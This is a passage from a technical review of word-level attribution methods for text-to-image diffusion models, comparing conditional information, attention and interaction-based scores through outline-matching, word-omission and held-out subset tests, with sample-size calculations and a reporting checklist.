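The score is less reliable as an amount of information for one prompt. The formula is correct on average over all prompts, but the proof for a single prompt drops a term that cancels only in the average. For two normal distributions with variance 1, one centered at 0, the formula gives about 1.6 times the true value. Squaring the difference between the two velocities, as in Kong and colleagues' second estimator, would avoid this error. Wang and colleagues also found that guided velocities worked better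 in practice, but using them takes the score further from the model's own probabilities. They did not run FLUX because it needed about four times as much computation.

Their estimator scores whole prompts, as does the related measure in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025), which also assumes an optimal denoiser. There seems to be no published decomposition by word for FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 or the Qwen image models. The assumption of an optimal denoiser may also be less accurate for some of these models than for Stable Diffusion 2.1. For example, the open versions of FLUX.1 were trained to imitate a larger model's guided output or to finish in a few steps, so their predictions are no longer meant to be the best estimate of the noise.

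## Checking an attribution against the model's behaviour

Attention, gradients, Shapley values and information estimates can give the same word different scores. One way to choose between them is to check which score best predicts what the model does when the prompt changes. Researchers call this property faithfulness. A user could use a faithful score for "hat" to predict how much removing the word would change the picture, without generating a new one.

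### Why matching an outline is a weak test

Many papers instead check whether a word's heat map matches the outline of the object it names. Kong and colleagues ran this check with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photographs from the COCO collection. They used 6,927 cases in which the caption mentioned an object that annotators had outlined. The table shows the average overlap (intersection over union), in percent:

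| Heat map | 1 step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image marked as the object | 14.94 | 14.94 |
| Attention (DAAM) | 37.89 | 34.90 |
| Conditional information | 21.73 | 33.24 |
| Both combined | 37.96 | 42.71 |

At 100 steps, attention is less than two points ahead of conditional information, and the combination beats both. The combined method records attention on separately noised copies of the photograph, at the noise levels that the information estimate uses, and apparently doesn't average the two maps. So changing how the noise was added raised the overlap for attention by almost eight points, with the same model, photographs and captions.

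The one-step results are even harder to explain if matching outlines measures a word's influence. With a single step, the network denoises a photograph whose noise is imperceptible, and attention matches the outlines better than it does over 100 steps. But Yi and colleagues found that removing the prompt near the end of denoising, when little noise remains, hardly changes the image. A map can therefore match outlines well by using the steps in which words affect the image least. The one-step comparison is unfair to conditional information, though, because that method needs many noise levels.

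An accurate map of influence could also score badly against object outlines. Kong and colleagues point out that a face or an edge can be more informative than the rest of an object, and that a vapor trail outside the outline can help identify an airplane. A map that highlighted the trail would score lower. The outlines show where an object is, which a segmentation network can find without access to the image generator.

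### Omitting a word and regenerating

Kong and colleagues also tested the scores by changing the caption. They used 100 of the photographs, ten for each of ten kinds of object:

1. Run the model's deterministic sampler backwards from the photograph, with its full caption, to recover the starting noise that would produce it.
2. Run the sampler forwards from this noise with the same caption, as a control. This almost always reproduced the photograph closely.
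3. Run it forwards again with the object word omitted from the caption.
4. Measure the pixel distance between the images with and without the word, and correlate it with the word's score.

At the image level, they correlated each word's total score with the total change across the photographs. At the pixel level, they correlated the heat map with the change at each pixel, then averaged the results over the photographs. Kong and colleagues report these correlations:

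| | Conditional information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Image level | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Pixel level | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Conditional information does better than attention on both measures, but neither score predicts the change well. Its correlation of 0.34 means a linear prediction from conditional information explains about 12% of the variation in how much the images change, compared with about 6% for attention.

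Conditional information's lead over attention at the image level is also uncertain. The paper gives margins of about ±0.01, but 100 independent photographs would give 95% intervals of roughly 0.15 to 0.50 for conditional information and 0.05 to 0.42 for attention, so the paper's margins cannot reflect the uncertainty from choosing these 100 photographs. Both methods were applied to the same photographs, so testing the difference directly would require the individual scores.

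The experiment compares one object word per photograph, so it doesn't show whether either score can rank the words within a prompt, which is what most users want.

Conditional information helped in one of the published examples, a photograph of a woman in a hospital. The attention map for "bed" highlights the bed, yet omitting the word has almost no effect on the image, presumably because the model tends to generate a bed in a hospital scene anyway. The conditional information of "bed" is low, which correctly reflects this small effect.

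### When a small edit changes the whole picture

Both scores worked well at the pixel level when omitting a word changed only one part of the image. In one such example, the correlations were 0.73 for conditional information and 0.77 for attention. They fell to 0.25 and −0.21 in an example where the whole image changed.

Both methods fail in the second case because they use only the original image. In a run without the word, a small early change can grow from step to step. If the omitted word is "dog", the furniture around the dog may also change, although both maps highlight only the dog.

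Measuring change by pixel distance may also have lowered the correlations, because it registers even slight shifts. A detector or a perceptual distance might correlate better with the scores, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes the same instability in a model built so that each token's relevance can be calculated directly. With the same seed, replacing the highly relevant token "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the picture completely. This is weak evidence for the relevance score, because such a replacement should change the picture whatever the score. A fairer test would also replace a low-relevance token with something equally different and compare the two changes.

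The same paper warns that high relevance does not mean the model has understood a word. The model may associate "flamingo" with purple and draw a purple cloud. A faithful score should still credit "flamingo" with that cloud, because faithfulness concerns the word's actual effect on the image, even if that effect is wrong.

A measurement can also be too coarse to detect a change. When Li and colleagues discouraged attention to the sink positions, average benchmark scores fell by only 0.19% for FLUX.1 and 0.36% for Z-Image. Individual images may have changed much more without lowering the scores, because such benchmarks mostly measure whether images fit their prompts.

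### Two information papers that seem to disagree

Dewan and colleagues used word removal to test DiffusionPID, their decomposition method. In one example, removing "mouse" from a prompt that also mentions a laptop barely changes the image, while removing "laptop" changes it drastically. In another, the model draws a giraffe with a cow's face, and removing "cow" changes little. The conditional information and attention maps are bright for both "mouse" and "cow", so Dewan and colleagues conclude that these scores are poor at identifying redundant words.

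This seems to contradict Kong and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kong and colleagues | Dewan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | real photographs | generated images, all with seed 42 |
| Text | ordinary captions | prompts designed to contain overlapping words |
| Start of the edited run | noise recovered from the photograph | the generated image with random noise added |
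| Control with the full text | yes | none described |
| Evidence | correlations over 100 photographs | selected examples |

The claims are also compatible. Kong and colleagues argue that omitting a word with low conditional information should have little effect. Omitting "mouse" or "cow" has little effect too, but these words have high conditional information, so they do not contradict the claim. Such words should be common when the correlation between conditional information and change in the image is only 0.34. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, omitting a word with above-median information would change the image by less than the median amount in 39% of cases.

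The editing method could also make a word look unnecessary. If the noise added to the image is weak enough for the mouse to remain partly visible, the model can restore it without the word "mouse". Removing "laptop" changed the image drastically, so the noise did not leave everything intact, but Dewan and colleagues don't state how much noise they added. They could have avoided the problem by generating the image again from seed 42 with the shorter prompt.

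Their explanation for "mouse" is that its redundancy is high and its unique information low. But in the notation used earlier, the conditional information of phrase 1 given phrase 2 is

$$i_{12}-i_2=u_1+s$$

If this is high and the unique part u₁ is low, the synergy s must be high, and removing the word removes the synergy too. Low unique information is therefore not enough to predict a small change. The equation may not hold exactly for their maps, which estimate information from squared differences between predictions, because these differences do not subtract in this way.

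Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone comparing two attribution methods first check that both use the same output, units and baseline, and that neither has a large approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as real. The two information papers have not yet been shown to disagree in this sense. Kong and colleagues have the better evidence, because they used a control and reported a result for all 100 photographs. Dewan and colleagues could settle the matter with their existing prompts by removing each word in turn and correlating the resulting changes with redundancy, unique information, conditional information and attention.

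### Predicting combinations that the fit has not seen

Removing one word at a time cannot show whether contributions add up. A better test is to measure v for some subsets of the words, fit an additive model to them and predict other subsets. The experimenter then adds a term for each pair of words and repeats the predictions:

$$\hat v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\beta_{ij}$$

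If the pair terms clearly reduce the error on the held-out subsets, the contributions do not add up on the chosen scale. If the predictions are bad both with and without the pair terms, interactions among three or more words may be the cause.

An additive model fitted to the empty prompt, "baseball" alone and "bat" alone has an error of 0.45 on the held-out prompt containing both words, which equals their interaction. A model with pair terms still fails on "hot air balloon". When fitted to every subset of the words except the full prompt, it predicts 0 for the full prompt because none of the subsets produced a balloon, but the true value is 1.

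Some of the error comes from chance. If the experimenter estimates v(S) from R images with independent seeds, the expected squared error is

$$\big(\hat v(S)-v(S)\big)^2+\frac{v(S)\,\big(1-v(S)\big)}{R}$$

The second term is the noise in the measured rate. With 20 images per subset, it can reach 0.0125, so even a perfect model can have a typical error of 0.11. Subtracting an estimate of this term from the held-out error leaves the model's own error.

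For a ten-word prompt, the additive model has 11 coefficients and the pair model has 56. Suppose the experimenter fits both by ordinary least squares to 150 random subsets, with 20 images each, and tests them on another 50 subsets, for a total of 4,000 images. At worst-case noise, uncertainty in the coefficients adds roughly 0.001 to the squared error of the additive model and 0.007 to that of the pair model. The pair model can therefore predict less accurately than the additive model even when there are real interactions, if they are small. Using more images or shrinking small coefficients towards zero reduces this added error.

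In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on language models. They hid random parts of each input and measured how well different explanations predicted the output on 10,000 test combinations. Their method, which searches for a small number of important interactions, predicted the outputs of long inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the separate scores assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative. The result shows that the test can detect useful interactions in text models, but not how common they are in image prompts.

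The test also applies to scores in other units, such as attention. One can add up the attention scores of the words in S, multiply the sum by a fitted factor and add a constant. If the result predicts v on held-out subsets no better than the average of v does, the attention scores are of little use for predicting the effects of removing words.

Random subsets of a ten-word prompt lack five words on average, but most users change only one or two. The error for subsets close to the full prompt should therefore be reported separately. Random deletion also produces strange prompts, and Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that an attribution can seem faithful because the model performs badly on unusual inputs. Yamamoto and colleagues took two useful precautions in their component-swapping test. They tested on different prompt pairs from those used to calculate the scores, and they counted images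 without a recognizable object or scene as failures.

An additive fit can have a high R² even when interactions are large, as with "baseball" and "bat". *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a related problem with linear models fitted to the outputs of neural networks that predict numbers. Some of the linear models matched the network closely but missed what made it more accurate than a simpler model. The paper is mainly about accuracy on the underlying data, which matters less to someone who only wants to explain an image generator.

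### How many images a comparison takes

Suppose the measurement is a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the image contains a hat, and every image has its own independent seed. A comparison that adds and subtracts the rates v_j of several prompts has a 95% interval of about ±h if each prompt has

$$n=\Big(\frac{1.96}{h}\Big)^2\sum_j v_j(1-v_j)$$

images. Each term in the sum is at most 0.25, which occurs when the attribute appears half the time. For an interval of ±0.1, the worst-case numbers are:

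| Quantity | Prompts | Images per prompt | Images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 1 | about 96 | about 96 |
| Difference between two prompts | 2 | about 192 | about 384 |
| Interaction of two words | 4 | about 384 | about 1,540 |
| Interaction of three words | 8 | about 768 | about 6,150 |

Measuring an interaction takes four times as many images as measuring a simple difference, because it involves twice as many prompts and each prompt needs twice as many images. Halving the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.05 requires four times as many images in either case. With 15 images per prompt, the worst-case interval for a difference is ±0.36, which is too wide to detect most effects.

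The experimenter needs fewer images when the rates are near 0 or 1. For the invented "baseball" and "bat" rates of 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95, the sum of p(1 − p) is 0.42 instead of the maximum of 1, so about 160 images per prompt are enough. The experimenter doesn't know these rates in advance but can estimate them with a small pilot run.

Using the same seeds for every prompt can further reduce the number of images needed. If the outcomes for two prompts have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the worst-case variance of their difference is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, estimating the difference takes 96 images per prompt instead of 192. Sharing seeds doesn't change the variance if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and increases it if they are negatively correlated.

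For an interaction, equal correlations among all four prompts also reduce the variance by a factor of 1 − ρ. However, the formula adds the results for the full and empty prompts and subtracts those for the single words. If seeds that give a hat with the full prompt also tend to give one with the empty prompt, but the single-word results are unrelated to either, sharing seeds increases the variance. It is therefore safest to calculate the interaction separately for each seed:

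$$D_s=m_{\text{both}}-m_1-m_2+m_{\text{none}}$$

The standard error of the interaction, with all the correlations included, is the standard deviation of D_s divided by the square root of the number of seeds.

Generating more images does not correct a detector's bias. If the detector misses 10% of hats and reports a hat in 10% of images without one, every measured difference and interaction is 80% of its true size. If the error rates differ between prompts, the detector can make an interaction appear where none exists.

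### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist has ten items for studies that use additive attribution scores. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and wrote it for models that make predictions, so it needs some adaptation to image generators:

| Checklist item | What to state for an image prompt |
|---|---|
| Model and output | model version, sampler, number of steps, guidance strength, any prompt rewriting, and the measurement on the image |
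| Features and display | whether the units are tokens, words or concepts, and how heat maps were rescaled or cut off |
| Baseline | what replaces an absent word |
| Value function | whether the replacement happens before or after text encoding, and whether v describes one seed or an average |
| Path or sampling | which subsets of words the study used, or which path and how many points |
| Mathematical properties | for example, whether the scores sum to the total effect |
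| Approximation | number of images, seeds and uncertainty |
| Sanity check | whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomized |
| Faithfulness and stability | error on held-out subsets, and how much the scores change after a trivial edit |
| Known failures | for example, synonyms, broken grammar or changes to the whole picture |

A single score per word does not show interactions between words, and the checklist does not explicitly include them. A study of prompt words should therefore also report the largest pair terms, with their intervals, and how much these terms improve predictions for held-out subsets.
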